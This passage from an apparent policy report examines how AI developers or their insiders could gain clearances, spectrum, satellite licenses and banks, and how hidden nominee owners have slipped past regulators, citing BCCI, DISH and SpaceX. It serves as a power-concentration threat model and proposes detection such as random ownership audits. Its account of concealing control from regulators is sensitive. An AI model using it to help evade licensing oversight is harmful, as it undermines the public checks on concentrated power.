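Anthropic's job postings are the most explicit. *PERSEC Management Specialist*, in a copy on a job board, describes a team that "owns the company’s Facility Security Clearances" and handles classified contracts for the military and intelligence agencies. An earlier posting, *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, was for someone to run the company's government security program. Anthropic therefore appears to have at least one facility clearance, though its level isn't public.

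OpenAI almost certainly has a facility clearance too. Its advertisement for a special programs manager describes work on intelligence and special access programs, which are among the government's most restricted. The job in its *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* posting includes helping to build classified facilities and get them accredited. Neither posting states outright that OpenAI holds the clearance.

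The Pentagon's agreements with other developers are weaker evidence that those companies hold their own facility clearances. In May 2026, it agreed to put AI systems from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle on its classified networks, according to Enterprise DNA's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified Networks*, which cites The Washington Post. Some of these companies have done classified work for years, but a company could be on the list without its own clearance if its model runs on someone else's approved system.

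Anthropic wasn't on the list, although it says Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk and begun to remove Claude from those networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. That label is separate from a facility clearance, so a developer can have cleared managers and approved facilities and still lose its classified customers.

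## What does it take to hold spectrum and run satellites or networks?

A company that wants its own mobile or satellite network needs radio spectrum, and other companies already hold many of the best frequencies. It often has to buy spectrum from one of them, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve the sale. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, waited 236 days for permission to buy a large block of spectrum from EchoStar, a satellite and phone company. SpaceX can't put that spectrum into full service until about November 2027.

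### Why spectrum is scarce

Two networks that transmit on the same frequency in the same place can interfere with each other, so for many bands the FCC gives one company exclusive rights in each area. The OCC, by contrast, can charter as many banks as it likes, because a new bank doesn't force an old one to close.

A newcomer can bid for those rights at an FCC auction, but only when the agency has a band to sell. Congress let the FCC's general power to hold auctions lapse in March 2023 and didn't restore it until July 2025. In between, even a developer with billions of dollars would mostly have had to buy or rent spectrum from a company that already had some.

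Satellite operators generally apply for a license instead of bidding for one. The FCC often makes several operators share a band, but some satellite bands are exclusive. In April 2026, the FCC ruled on requests from three companies for access to bands that satellites use to reach phones and other devices. It confirmed that EchoStar had exclusive rights to one of these bands, around 2 GHz, and dismissed SpaceX's petition for a rule change. By then, SpaceX had agreed to buy EchoStar's rights.

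### How the FCC judges a buyer

Under the Communications Act, the FCC must approve a transfer before a license changes hands, and it judges the buyer as if the buyer were applying for a new license. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on SpaceX and EchoStar sets out the steps:

1. The FCC checks the buyer's citizenship, character, finances and technical ability, and whether the deal complies with the law.
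2. It looks for harm to the public, above all to competition. It can consider future competition more broadly than an antitrust court would.
3. It weighs the benefits, which the applicants must prove are more likely than not. Benefits in the distant future count for less.
4. It can attach conditions to reduce the harms or secure the benefits. If it still can't find that the deal serves the public interest, or if an important fact is in serious dispute, it must order a hearing.

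The FCC starts its competition review with a spectrum screen. It looks more closely at any local market where the buyer would hold about a third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service, currently 385 megahertz. SpaceX passed because it would hold at most 75 megahertz in any market. Like FERC's market-power tests, the screen does not measure a buyer's lead in AI.

The FCC can refuse a buyer in the "public interest," but it defines harms as things that frustrate the aims of the Communications Act or related laws. An official who thought a buyer already had too much power, or who feared a coup, would have to object on communications grounds, for example that one person could cut off a large part of the country's phones.

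### Owners at home and abroad

The FCC requires an applicant to disclose everyone who holds an interest of 10 percent or more. After an objector alleged Chinese influence over SpaceX, the company told the FCC that none of its holders of that size was a Chinese citizen. FINRA, by comparison, requires a new brokerage to name every owner. The three lawyers who each held 8 percent of a bank for someone else would each be below the FCC's threshold, though an applicant must also name whoever actually controls it.

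The Communications Act bars foreign governments and their representatives from holding any of these licenses. It has further limits for broadcasters and common carriers, which are companies that offer phone or similar service to the public:

- A foreign citizen or foreign company can't hold the license.
- Foreigners generally can't directly own or vote more than 20 percent of the company that holds the license.
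- Foreigners can own or vote more than 25 percent of that company's American parent only if the FCC allows it.

The 25 percent limit applies to the combined stake of all foreign holders. Suppose a Persian Gulf wealth fund owns 15 percent of an AI developer, a Japanese company owns 8 percent and European investors own 5 percent. Together they own 28 percent, so the developer would need the FCC's consent before its subsidiary could become a mobile carrier. The FCC commonly gives this consent. For example, Germany's Deutsche Telekom owns most of T-Mobile US, one of the three largest American carriers.

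These percentage limits don't cover a network that a company runs only for itself. A developer that used licensed spectrum to control its own robots would face only the ban on foreign governments holding licenses.

Security agencies also review some applications. If a company with significant foreign owners wants to carry international calls, land an undersea cable or exceed the limits on foreign ownership, the FCC generally refers the case to a group called Team Telecom. The attorney general chairs the group, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security are the other members. The group can tell the FCC it has no objection, ask for conditions or recommend that the FCC refuse.

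A 2020 executive order gives Team Telecom 120 days for a first review and another 90 days if it needs a second. The 120 days begin only when the chair decides that the applicant has fully answered the agencies' questions, so the whole process can take longer than 210 days. Before the order, reviews had no fixed time limit. China Mobile's American subsidiary, for example, applied in September 2011 to carry international calls, and the FCC denied the application in May 2019.

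A developer with only American owners would normally avoid this review. The FCC's order on SpaceX and EchoStar doesn't mention Team Telecom.

### SpaceX buys EchoStar's spectrum

EchoStar's subsidiary DISH had promised in 2019 to build a new national 5G network. In 2025 EchoStar delayed interest payments while the FCC was investigating its use of its licenses. The investigations ended once EchoStar agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX. Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals* (2025) cites an analyst who thought the FCC had been trying to force a sale. If he was right, the FCC helped bring about a deal that it also had to approve.

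SpaceX was buying about 65 megahertz of spectrum. It had previously been leasing 10 megahertz nationwide from T-Mobile, and a wider band can carry more data. The FCC describes the deal as worth $17 billion, but elsewhere in its order it lists about $8 billion in cash, $2 billion in interest payments and over $10 billion in SpaceX stock. The $17 billion figure may date from before the companies added more licenses to the deal.

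The companies applied on September 18, 2025. They added the extra licenses in November, after a government shutdown had closed the FCC's electronic licensing system. According to the FCC's *Revised Pleading Cycle Established for Applications of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2025), the agency paused the comment period and started a new one on November 25. Replies were due on January 8, 2026, more than six weeks later than planned. Two bureau chiefs approved the applications on May 12, without a vote of the commissioners.

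The licenses go first to a Nevada trust, with a subsidiary of the bank BNY Mellon as trustee and SpaceX as the only beneficiary. The trust is due to pass them to SpaceX around November 30, 2027. The companies said they needed the time to get approvals abroad and move existing services off the spectrum. The trustee is in effect a nominee owner, but the arrangement is openly disclosed, and the FCC was satisfied that it knew who would end up with the licenses. The FCC approved both transfers together and waived its rule that companies complete a transfer within 180 days.

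The FCC also waived the requirement to build a network on the ground. EchoStar's licenses required it to cover 70 or 75 percent of the population in each area, depending on the band. SpaceX argued that a satellite and a cell tower can't serve the same place on the same frequencies at the same time, so building all those towers would defeat the purpose of its satellite network. The FCC agreed and replaced the old targets with commitments that SpaceX had offered after talks with its staff:

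| Deadline | Signal strength compared with noise and interference | Availability | Upload speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2029 | About 3 times as strong (5 dB) | 70% of the time | 100 kbps per megahertz |
| November 30, 2031 | About 3 times as strong (5 dB) | 80% of the time | 200 kbps per megahertz |
| November 30, 2036 | 10 times as strong (10 dB) | 90% of the time | 300 kbps per megahertz |

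SpaceX must meet these targets outdoors in 90 percent of each license area, and at least 95 percent of users must get the upload speed. On a 5-megahertz block, the final target works out to 1.5 megabits per second.

If SpaceX misses the early targets, its final deadline can move up by as much as three years. If it misses the final deadline in an area, it automatically loses the license there and can't get it back. A developer that bought spectrum only to keep it from rivals would therefore eventually lose it, but could hold it for years first, probably longer than its private lead in AI would last.

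As a condition of the sale, the FCC ordered EchoStar to put $2.4 billion into a fund for claims from tower owners and builders, who complained that EchoStar was refusing to pay for work on the network it was abandoning. EchoStar called this an "unprecedented involuntary escrow condition" (Forrester, 2026, *FCC approves EchoStar's spectrum sale to SpaceX/AT&T*). The FCC acknowledged that the situation was new but relied on its power to protect the public interest. It could presumably impose a new kind of condition on an AI developer too if its leaders saw a reason.

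SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, while the FCC was still reviewing the application. In its order, the FCC mentioned the acquisition in one sentence of a description of SpaceX's businesses, and did not discuss what an AI developer might do with a national phone network or whether AI systems would run it.

### Satellites need their own license

A company with the right to use a frequency still needs a separate license to operate satellites on it. SpaceX applied for a satellite license the day after it filed the EchoStar application, and in October 2026 the FCC authorized up to 15,000 satellites that connect directly to phones. Until the trust hands over the licenses, SpaceX can only test the satellites on EchoStar's frequencies, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 15,000 Satellites for Starlink Mobile* (2026).

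Satellite operators normally have to lease spectrum from a ground carrier to offer direct-to-phone service. The Vanguard USA's *FCC clears SpaceX for 15,000 direct-to-phone satellites* reports that the FCC waived this rule for some bands because SpaceX would otherwise have to "enter into a leasing arrangement with itself". SpaceX can therefore sell mobile service without a partner.

On June 11, 2026, SpaceX applied to acquire more spectrum by taking over a company that holds three licenses in the 1695–1710 MHz band. The seller was Tristar License Group, and the licenses cover about 4 percent of the US population, according to a public notice from the FCC (2026). SpaceX asked for waivers and conditions like those in the EchoStar deal. The FCC approved the purchase about four months later, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on October 22 in *FCC Approves Starlink's Bid To Take Over Tristar Licenses*.

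Two weeks before that approval, SpaceX announced a deal for nationwide spectrum at 800 MHz, according to the Russian-language article *SpaceX создаёт Starlink Mobile нового поколения без мёртвых зон* (2026). Lower frequencies pass through walls more easily, so they would improve indoor coverage. The FCC gives extra scrutiny to purchases of spectrum below 1 GHz that leave the buyer with about a third of such spectrum in a local market.

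| Request | Applied | FCC's decision | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Tristar's licenses | June 11, 2026 | Approval reported October 22, 2026 | About 4 months |
| SpaceX, EchoStar's licenses | September 18, 2025 | Approved May 12, 2026 | 236 days |
| SpaceX, data-center satellites | January 2026 | Approved with limits November 25, 2026 | About 10 months |
| SpaceX, phone satellites | September 19, 2025 | Partly approved October 6, 2026 | 382 days |
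| Globalstar, phone satellites | February 2025 | Approval announced October 19, 2026 | About 20 months |
| SpaceX, second-generation Starlink | May 2020 | Half approved by January 2026, the rest deferred | Over 5½ years so far |

Globalstar waited about 20 months for permission to operate just 48 satellites and six spares, according to The Vanguard USA's *FCC authorizes Globalstar’s C-3 direct-to-phone network*. The slowest case is SpaceX's application for its second-generation Starlink satellites, which dates to May 2020 according to file numbers in the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026). The FCC approved 7,500 of those satellites in 2022 and another 7,500 in January 2026. It put off a decision on the other 14,988, according to *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (Forrester, 2026).

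The FCC has been trying to speed up satellite licensing. In August 2025 its commissioners voted unanimously to simplify the process, and Chairman Brendan Carr said the staff had already cut the backlog nearly in half, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts New Satellite Licensing Reforms* (2025).

### A million data centers in orbit

In January 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as solar-powered data centers for AI. The FCC began accepting public comments on February 4 and received more than 1,500, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). Amazon's satellite division, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society formally asked the FCC to refuse the request.

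The FCC approved the plan on November 25. This time it did consider AI, but as a reason for approval. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), the agency said the satellites would help the United States advance in AI. The objections it discussed concerned collisions, satellites that fail to leave orbit, and debris that could hurt people on the ground.

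The approval is narrower than readers might assume from the headline number. According to TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world*, the satellites would communicate mainly by laser, and the license covers the radio links for backup and emergency control. The approved orbits run from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, although SpaceX had asked to go up to 2,000. SpaceX must also file more documents before launching any satellites not covered by the debris plans the FCC has accepted.

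The deadlines are loose. SpaceX needs one working satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the 1 million by 2035, half by 2038 and all of them by November 2040. A tenth is 100,000 satellites, compared with about 17,000 in orbit today. SpaceX hopes to start as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

Nobody has shown that orbital data centers can compete with those on the ground. If they can, a developer could use solar power in orbit and avoid the slow permitting that terrestrial power projects face. The developer would still need an FCC license and permission to launch, but both come from federal agencies, so a friendly administration could speed up both. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, was still waiting for an answer to a similar request when SpaceX got its approval.

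### Networks without a spectrum license

Anyone can use Wi-Fi frequencies without a license, as long as the equipment is an approved type and stays within the FCC's power limits. Users can't interfere with licensed services and must accept interference from others. Unlicensed access is good enough for a developer to run robots throughout a factory.

For a larger site, a developer could use the shared band at 3.5 GHz. The Navy and other longstanding users have first claim to it, followed by companies that bought priority licenses at auction. Anyone else can use whatever is left. An automated database assigns the frequencies, so a developer could cover a whole campus without buying spectrum or waiting for the FCC to rule on an application. The developer would have to register its base stations, but the database is designed to prevent interference rather than to screen networks by purpose.

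Fiber-optic cables and lasers need no spectrum license, so a developer can link its data centers without one. Unlicensed and shared bands are poorly suited to a national phone service because the signals are weak and users have no guarantee against interference. But these bands may be enough for weapons. Many consumer drones already use Wi-Fi frequencies, and the tiny drones in the Forethought scenario might need little radio contact if they could steer themselves.

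A company can also ignore the FCC and transmit anyway. It would struggle to run an illegal phone network with millions of customers, since the FCC could trace the signals and phone makers would be unlikely to cooperate. Launching a few satellites without permission is easier. In January 2018, the startup Swarm Technologies launched four on an Indian rocket after the FCC refused permission because they might be too small to track. Swarm paid $900,000 to settle the case and got a license for 150 satellites the following year. SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

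## Can a hidden or nominee owner get through?

Yes, a hidden owner can get through, sometimes for years. In the 1980s a foreign bank secretly controlled one of the largest banking companies in Washington, D.C., for about nine years, although the official buyers had told the Federal Reserve that the foreign bank would have no part in running the company. Agencies rely mostly on applicants to name their owners, and they usually ask only about owners whose stakes are above a certain size.

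Many AI insiders would have no need to hide their ownership, because an American founder with a clean record can put his own name on nearly every application described so far. Hiding would help owners an agency would turn away, such as a developer that can't own a full-service bank because it also sells AI, a founder who can't get a clearance, or a foreign government that wants a share of a phone network.

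### How a large stake becomes a small one

The FCC's threshold for listing an owner is 10 percent. For indirect stakes, it multiplies the percentages along the chain of ownership, under a rule that FindLaw reproduces. If a man owns 40 percent of an investment fund, and the fund owns 20 percent of a company with a spectrum license, he counts as holding 8 percent of the company, so the company doesn't have to list him.

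As an exception, if someone owns more than half of a company in the chain, or actually controls it with a smaller stake, the applicant must treat that link as 100 percent.

| The man's position in the fund | Fund's share of the license-holder | He counts as holding | Must the company list him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 40%, no control | 20% | 8% | No |
| Owns 40%, chooses the managers | 20% | 20% | Yes |
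| Owns 51% | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Owns 49% of a company that owns 49% of the fund, no control of either | 40% | 9.6% | No |

The rule works well when everyone is honest. The applicant must also name the real party in interest, whatever share that party holds, so the form must legally include anyone who secretly directs the arrangement. But the FCC can't tell from an application that a 40 percent investor also chooses the fund's managers. The applicant may not know either, because its shareholder list shows the fund but not the fund's investors.

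A lower threshold would reveal more people, but it would be burdensome to apply to large companies, which have thousands of shareholders, nearly all of them without influence. FINRA can demand the name of every owner partly because most new brokerages are small.

### BCCI and First American

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. Its main companies were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and it did much of its business from London, so no one country supervised all of it. In the late 1970s, a group of BCCI's Middle Eastern clients began buying shares in Financial General Bankshares, which owned banks in and around Washington. The SEC sued the buyers in 1978 for not disclosing that they were acting together. The buyers settled and then bid openly for the whole company.

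The Federal Reserve rightly suspected that BCCI was behind the purchase, and at a hearing in April 1981 its officials asked what BCCI's role would be. The investors said they were paying with their own money, and their lawyer Clark Clifford, a former secretary of defense, said BCCI would have no function in the company. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase that August. The investors took over in 1982, renamed the company First American Bankshares and made Clifford its chairman.

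In fact BCCI had lent several of the investors the money for their shares. It held the shares as security and privately agreed that the investors wouldn't have to repay the loans. The investors had nothing at stake, so BCCI effectively owned the shares.

In 1985 the CIA told officials at the Treasury and the OCC that BCCI had secretly gained control of the company, but the information didn't reach the Federal Reserve. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, began investigating BCCI in 1989. In 1990 BCCI's own auditors examined its loans against the American company's shares, and the Federal Reserve obtained evidence of what the investors had denied in 1981. It ordered BCCI to give up the shares in March 1991.

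By then BCCI was close to collapse. Regulators in several countries shut it down that July over a much larger fraud, and in December it agreed to plead guilty and forfeit its American assets, worth about $550 million. Kamal Adham, a former head of Saudi intelligence and one of the nominees, pleaded guilty in 1992 and agreed to pay $105 million and cooperate with prosecutors. Clifford and his law partner Robert Altman, First American's president, said that BCCI had deceived them too. A jury acquitted Altman, and Clifford never stood trial because of his health.

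In 1981 the Federal Reserve asked who was paying and got a false answer. The loan records that would have disproved it belonged to a bank outside the Fed's reach. An American agency would have the same trouble today if a nominee's money came from a lender in a country that didn't cooperate.

### DISH and its two small bidders

DISH, the satellite television company, hid far less than BCCI did. Its case involves a different trick, which is to disclose a large investor openly but describe it as passive in the paperwork.

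In late 2014 and early 2015 the FCC auctioned more than 1,600 spectrum licenses. It offered a 25 percent discount to businesses with average revenues of $15 million a year or less. Two new companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, claimed that discount on winning bids of $13.3 billion. Both had almost no revenue, and neither had any officers or directors when it first applied. DISH, with revenues of more than $13 billion a year, owned 85 percent of each and supplied about 98 percent of the money for their bids.

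The two companies filed their agreements with DISH after the auction, according to the government's later Supreme Court filing (Ellison, Lewis and colleagues, *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*). The FCC therefore knew who owned them, but it had to decide whether DISH also controlled them. If DISH did, its revenues would count as theirs and they would lose the discount.

Since 1963, the FCC has asked the same six questions: who has free use of the equipment, who runs the business from day to day, who sets policy, who hires and fires, who pays the bills and who gets the profits. *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Millett, 2022), the second of two appeals court opinions in the case, reviews the answers for Northstar and SNR. DISH had agreed to build and run both companies' networks. As their manager, it could hire and fire many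 of the workers, and neither company could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without its permission. Most of the profits would go to DISH because the companies owed it billions of dollars.

The agreements also made it very hard for the companies to stay independent. Five years after each company got its licenses, its other owners would have a single 30-day period when they could make DISH buy them out at a guaranteed profit. If they didn't, the company's loans would come due within two years. The company couldn't repay them without building a business, and DISH could stop it from borrowing the money to build one or from selling to anyone else. Ellison and colleagues point out that the 30 days fell exactly when the companies could first sell to a big buyer without paying back their discounts.

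Several parties asked the FCC to refuse the discounts. Some rival bidders complained that DISH and the two companies had coordinated their bids, making one bidder look like three. In August 2015, about six months after the companies filed their full applications, the FCC found that DISH controlled both and denied them about $3.3 billion in discounts. The companies paid full price for some licenses and gave up the others, which cost them roughly $515 million in interim penalties.

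DISH's general counsel said the company had followed 20 years of FCC precedent and complied with the law, as Connectivity Business News reported. In 2017, the court agreed that DISH controlled the companies but ruled that the FCC should have let them try to fix the problem. The companies then canceled the management agreements and turned most of their debt to DISH into preferred shares. The FCC refused again in 2020, because DISH could still block large loans and had gained the power to stop the companies from leasing out their spectrum. DISH's chairman, Charlie Ergen, complained that the agency had turned down several requests for meetings, according to RCR Wireless News' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms*. In June 2022, more than seven years after the auction, the court sided with the FCC.

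DISH still got the spectrum that SNR and Northstar had kept. SNR's other owners had used their right to sell their stakes to DISH in November 2021, and Northstar's did the same the following year. DISH's parent, EchoStar, now owns both companies outright, and in May 2026 the FCC approved the transfer of their licenses, among others, to SpaceX. The FCC took away a discount and collected penalties, but it had no reason to keep the licenses from DISH, which could lawfully hold spectrum in its own name. A finding of control would hurt an AI developer much more if it secretly controlled a bank it had no right to own.

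One of the rivals, Vermont National Telephone Company, also sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private party sue on the government's behalf over false claims and keep part of what it recovers. It accused DISH and the two bidders of making false certifications and manipulating the auction rules. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it, according to Justia's *USA, ex rel. Vermont National Telephone Company v. Northstar Spectrum, LLC* (2022). Sidley's *DOJ Continues to Leverage Polansky in Seeking (c)(2)(A) Dismissals* describes how the Justice Department, under new leadership, later asked the trial court to dismiss the case. A magistrate judge recommended granting the request. Courts give the department wide latitude to end such suits, so they are less of a threat to a company with friends in government.

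### The argument over SpaceX's investors

SpaceX's case is still in dispute, and nobody has shown that the company broke the law. It concerns small shareholders who may never have had to be named on any form.

In 2021 Iqbaljit Kahlon, an investor close to SpaceX's leadership, had the chance to buy more than half a billion dollars of the company's stock. He raised $50 million of that from Leo Group, a Shanghai company. Leo then mentioned SpaceX in a regulatory filing in China, and the Chinese business press reported it. SpaceX had Leo's purchase canceled. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, later testified that the coverage was unhelpful to a government contractor.

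The failed deal led to a lawsuit in Delaware between Kahlon and another investor, and the court records contain most of what the public knows. ProPublica reported in March 2025 that, according to Kahlon, SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors but found them "acceptable" if they came in through companies in places such as the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands. Kahlon's lawyers said in a filing that he had helped Chinese investors buy in this way several times. Johnsen, however, said SpaceX had no formal policy and that he asked fund managers to stay away from Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean owners.

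Foreigners often buy American shares through Cayman companies, commonly to save tax. It is more unusual for the American company to prefer this. ProPublica asked 13 lawyers and other experts about SpaceX's arrangement. Twelve had never heard of an American company with such a requirement and could think of no purpose except to conceal Chinese ownership. The thirteenth had heard of companies doing it for that reason. Even so, the experts thought the motive could be fairly innocent, since SpaceX might have wanted to keep lawful investments from drawing the attention of journalists and Congress.

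More testimony came out in October 2025, after ProPublica asked the court to unseal it and SpaceX fought the request. Kahlon said some Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table", the company's list of shareholders. All the Chinese investors known until then had bought into funds that held SpaceX shares. He gave no names or amounts in the released testimony.

In February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about foreign investment in SpaceX. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), asked how many shares belonged to investors with ties to China or other adversaries, whether those investors could see nonpublic information, and whether the Pentagon had known about them before the press did. It also asked whether SpaceX was subject to any remedies for foreign ownership, control or influence. The senators thought SpaceX's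 purchase of xAI made these questions more pressing. They acknowledged that no public evidence showed what percentage of the company Chinese investors owned, or that those investors influenced how it was run.

A group called Frequency Forward had asked the FCC to block SpaceX's purchase of EchoStar's spectrum. It cited the Delaware testimony and argued that the Chinese Communist Party controlled Elon Musk through his business interests in China. SpaceX called the claims inaccurate and said that none of the large holders it had disclosed was a Chinese citizen. It said the Delaware case was about an investment firm that SpaceX had forced to reject about $50 million from Chinese sources.

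The FCC agreed with SpaceX in May 2026. It found that the articles Frequency Forward cited didn't sufficiently support the claim that SpaceX had "disclosable investors" from China. It also found nothing in the record showing that loans to Musk's companies gave China control over him, and it saw no need for a hearing.

The FCC and Kahlon can both be right. The senators' letter values SpaceX at around $800 billion, so a shareholder would need about $80 billion of stock to reach 10 percent. The Chinese investments with a publicly known price come to well under $100 million, which is less than 0.0125 percent of the company. A hundred investors of that size could be on SpaceX's list of shareholders without the FCC hearing about any of them.

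Stakes that small don't bring control, and the public evidence suggests a greater risk that an investor learns something secret than that China directs the company. Kahlon had offered Leo quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits, and interviews with Johnsen. Other agencies might be more concerned about that access than the FCC, but companies have to report Chinese investments to the government only in limited circumstances. The federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks can open an investigation itself, but it usually has no authority over small, purely passive stakes.

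SpaceX confirmed in December 2025 that it planned to list its shares on the stock market in 2026. A listing would do little to settle the argument, because a prospectus generally has to name directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. If SpaceX were valued at $800 billion, an investor could hold $39 billion of its shares without having to be named.

### Who notices a hidden owner

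In all three cases, the agency learned the important facts from a company's own filings or from outsiders. The Federal Reserve questioned BCCI's investors directly but learned little until prosecutors and auditors had examined the loans. Northstar and SNR disclosed their agreements with DISH because the rules required it, and rivals then argued about what the agreements meant. SpaceX's Chinese investors became publicly known because a Chinese company followed disclosure rules at home, two investors had a dispute, and reporters went to court to get the records.

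Rivals are probably the most reliable of these outsiders, but only where they stand to lose business and have public information to examine. Every license that went to Northstar was one another bidder didn't get, and the auction results were public. After the auction, The Wall Street Journal published a graphic of DISH's ties to Northstar, according to RCR Wireless News' *Northstar disputes FCC decision to revoke bidding credits*. Rivals can see less in other industries. When the small banks' trade group opposed Catena's charter, it objected to what the bank would do, and the full ownership chart was in the confidential volume. Competitors for classified work can't even consult a list of cleared companies.

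A lawsuit or a newspaper story depends on luck. If Kahlon and the other investor had settled quickly, the testimony might never have existed.

### What can go wrong with a nominee

Using a nominee is risky for an insider. The nominee usually has to sign a statement that can bring a prison sentence if it is false, and in FCC applications a willful false statement can also lead to the company losing its license (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The nominee therefore has a strong reason to talk first if investigators start to suspect the arrangement, as Adham did after prosecutors charged him.

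A nominee holds the legal power over the shares. If a founder secretly pays for a friend's shares in a bank, the friend can vote them as he likes, sell them or leave them to his children. The founder is unlikely to get a court to enforce an agreement made to deceive a regulator.

A founder who uses a nominee can protect himself with loans, vetoes and options to buy, but every such document is evidence of control. DISH's agreements kept two companies dependent on it for years, and the FCC used those agreements to show that DISH controlled them. BCCI kept its agreements private, but investigators eventually found them. If the founder puts nothing in writing, investigators have much less to find, but he has to trust the nominee completely. A wife, a brother or a long-serving employee might deserve that trust, but they are also the first people an examiner would connect to him.

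A hidden owner needs human helpers, but only a few, and he can pay them extremely well. Timing also favors him, since BCCI's control lasted about nine years, far longer than most estimates of a private lead in AI. The threat of prison matters much less to someone who expects to control the prosecutors by the time they find out. It should matter more to his nominee, who would be taking the same risk for a smaller reward.

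### The cases nobody counts

We can't tell from this how often hidden owners succeed. We know about BCCI because it failed. If it had been a sound bank with careful auditors, and prosecutors had taken no interest in it, its ownership of First American might still be secret. An average of how long known concealments lasted would leave out the undiscovered ones, which could be the longest.

These cases may also understate how good agencies are at catching nominees. An examiner who spots a suspicious shareholder during an application may ask about him, and the applicant may then withdraw. Bank regulators have usually handled weak applications this way, so there is little public record of their successes.

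Of the three cases, only BCCI is a proven example of a hidden owner getting through licensing and taking control of the licensed business. DISH disclosed its stakes and lost an argument about what they meant, and SpaceX may not have been obliged to disclose anything. One confirmed case shows that concealment can work against an agency that is already suspicious, but not how often it works.

A regulator could estimate how often hidden owners get through by choosing license-holders at random and tracing the money behind every large stake back to a person. The Internal Revenue Service similarly audits some randomly chosen tax returns to estimate how much people cheat. The checks would be slow and intrusive, and owners who used foreign lenders would still be hard to trace. But they would catch some nominees whom no rival, reporter or angry business partner had a reason to look for.

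## Does buying a license-holder avoid the wait?

Buying a licensed company is often faster than applying for a license, but how much faster depends on the industry. A buyer can complete the purchase of a derivatives exchange before the exchange's regulator has heard of it. Buying a brokerage takes 30 days' notice, and buying a bank normally takes at least 60. The new owners of the power company AES needed nine months from signing the deal to closing it.

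Most licensing laws require change-of-control approval for purchases, which is a regulator's consent to a licensed company's new controlling owner. Under the FCC's version, SpaceX waited 236 days for EchoStar's spectrum. Elsewhere the rules vary widely, and some require only that the buyer or the company notify the regulator.

| What the buyer acquires | Trigger | Clock | What the regulator learns about the buyer |
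|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (Change in Bank Control Act) | 25% of a class of voting shares, or sometimes 10% | 60 days' notice before closing, up to 180 with extensions | Identity, career, finances, source of the money, plans for major changes |
| Brokerage (FINRA Rule 1017) | 25% of the equity | 30 days' notice before closing; the decision can come afterwards | Names, stakes, source of the money |
| Derivatives exchange (CFTC rules) | 10% of the equity | Notice within ten business days after a firm commitment | The transaction, and more if the CFTC asks |
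| Power company (section 203 of the Federal Power Act) | Control of facilities that FERC regulates, generally worth over $10 million | Approval before closing, due in 180 days, with one extension of up to 180 more | Corporate structure, energy affiliates, terms of the deal, effects on competition and rates |
| Cleared contractor (industrial security rules) | A change of ownership that affects control, or the start of merger talks with a foreign buyer | A report to DCSA, which has no fixed deadline to respond | New owners and managers, foreign ties |

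### A bank in two to six months

The 25 percent trigger for banks applies to the combined stake of everyone who acts together. It falls to 10 percent if the bank's shares are registered with the SEC or if nobody else would own more. Under eCFR's *Transactions requiring prior notice*, the Federal Reserve presumes that people are acting together if they have any understanding, written or not, about buying or voting the shares. It also presumes this of close relatives, including in-laws, without evidence of an understanding. A founder who put shares in the names of his wife and brother would have to add their stakes to his own or persuade the Federal Reserve that they were acting independently.

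The 60 days begin once the notice is complete. The buyer must announce the purchase, under his own name, in a newspaper where the bank has its head office, and the public gets 20 days to comment. The Federal Reserve's *Change in Bank Control* (2023) says officials must investigate the competence, experience, integrity and finances of each person "by and for whom" the shares are being bought, which covers both a nominee and the person behind him. Officials must also check for themselves that the notice is accurate.

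The Federal Reserve can extend the initial 60 days by 30 without giving a special reason. It can then add two periods of up to 45 days each if the buyer left something out, got something important wrong or cooperated poorly, or if officials need longer to check the buyer's record on money-laundering rules. If the Federal Reserve hasn't objected by the end of the review, which can last at most 180 days, the buyer can complete the purchase. An applicant for a new charter, by contrast, can't open the bank until the agency approves it.

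The OCC (2023) requires the same 60 days' notice from anyone who wants to control a national bank. Both agencies review a buyer's character and finances much as they would for a new bank. They spend less effort on whether the bank is viable, because it already has customers, systems and deposit insurance.

In 2026, a group of former Iberiabank executives bought MC Bancshares, the parent of a $490 million bank in Morgan City, Louisiana. They raised more than $225 million from friends and family for the acquisition. Mark Tipton, now the bank's president, told Stewart that the existing infrastructure helps "jumpstart your business plan", whereas the founders of a new bank start from zero. The buyers were also career bankers, which examiners hope to see.

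An AI developer's founder could buy a bank in his own name on 60 days' notice, but the developer itself could not if the purchase would make it a bank holding company. It would have to apply under the Bank Holding Company Act, and its AI business would be as much of an obstacle as it is for a new bank. The developer could still buy a trust bank that makes no commercial loans.

Neither buyer could freely change the bank's business. The notice must describe any plans for major changes to the bank's business or management. The buyer of a new bank also inherits limits on changing its business plan, like those on Mercury's bank.

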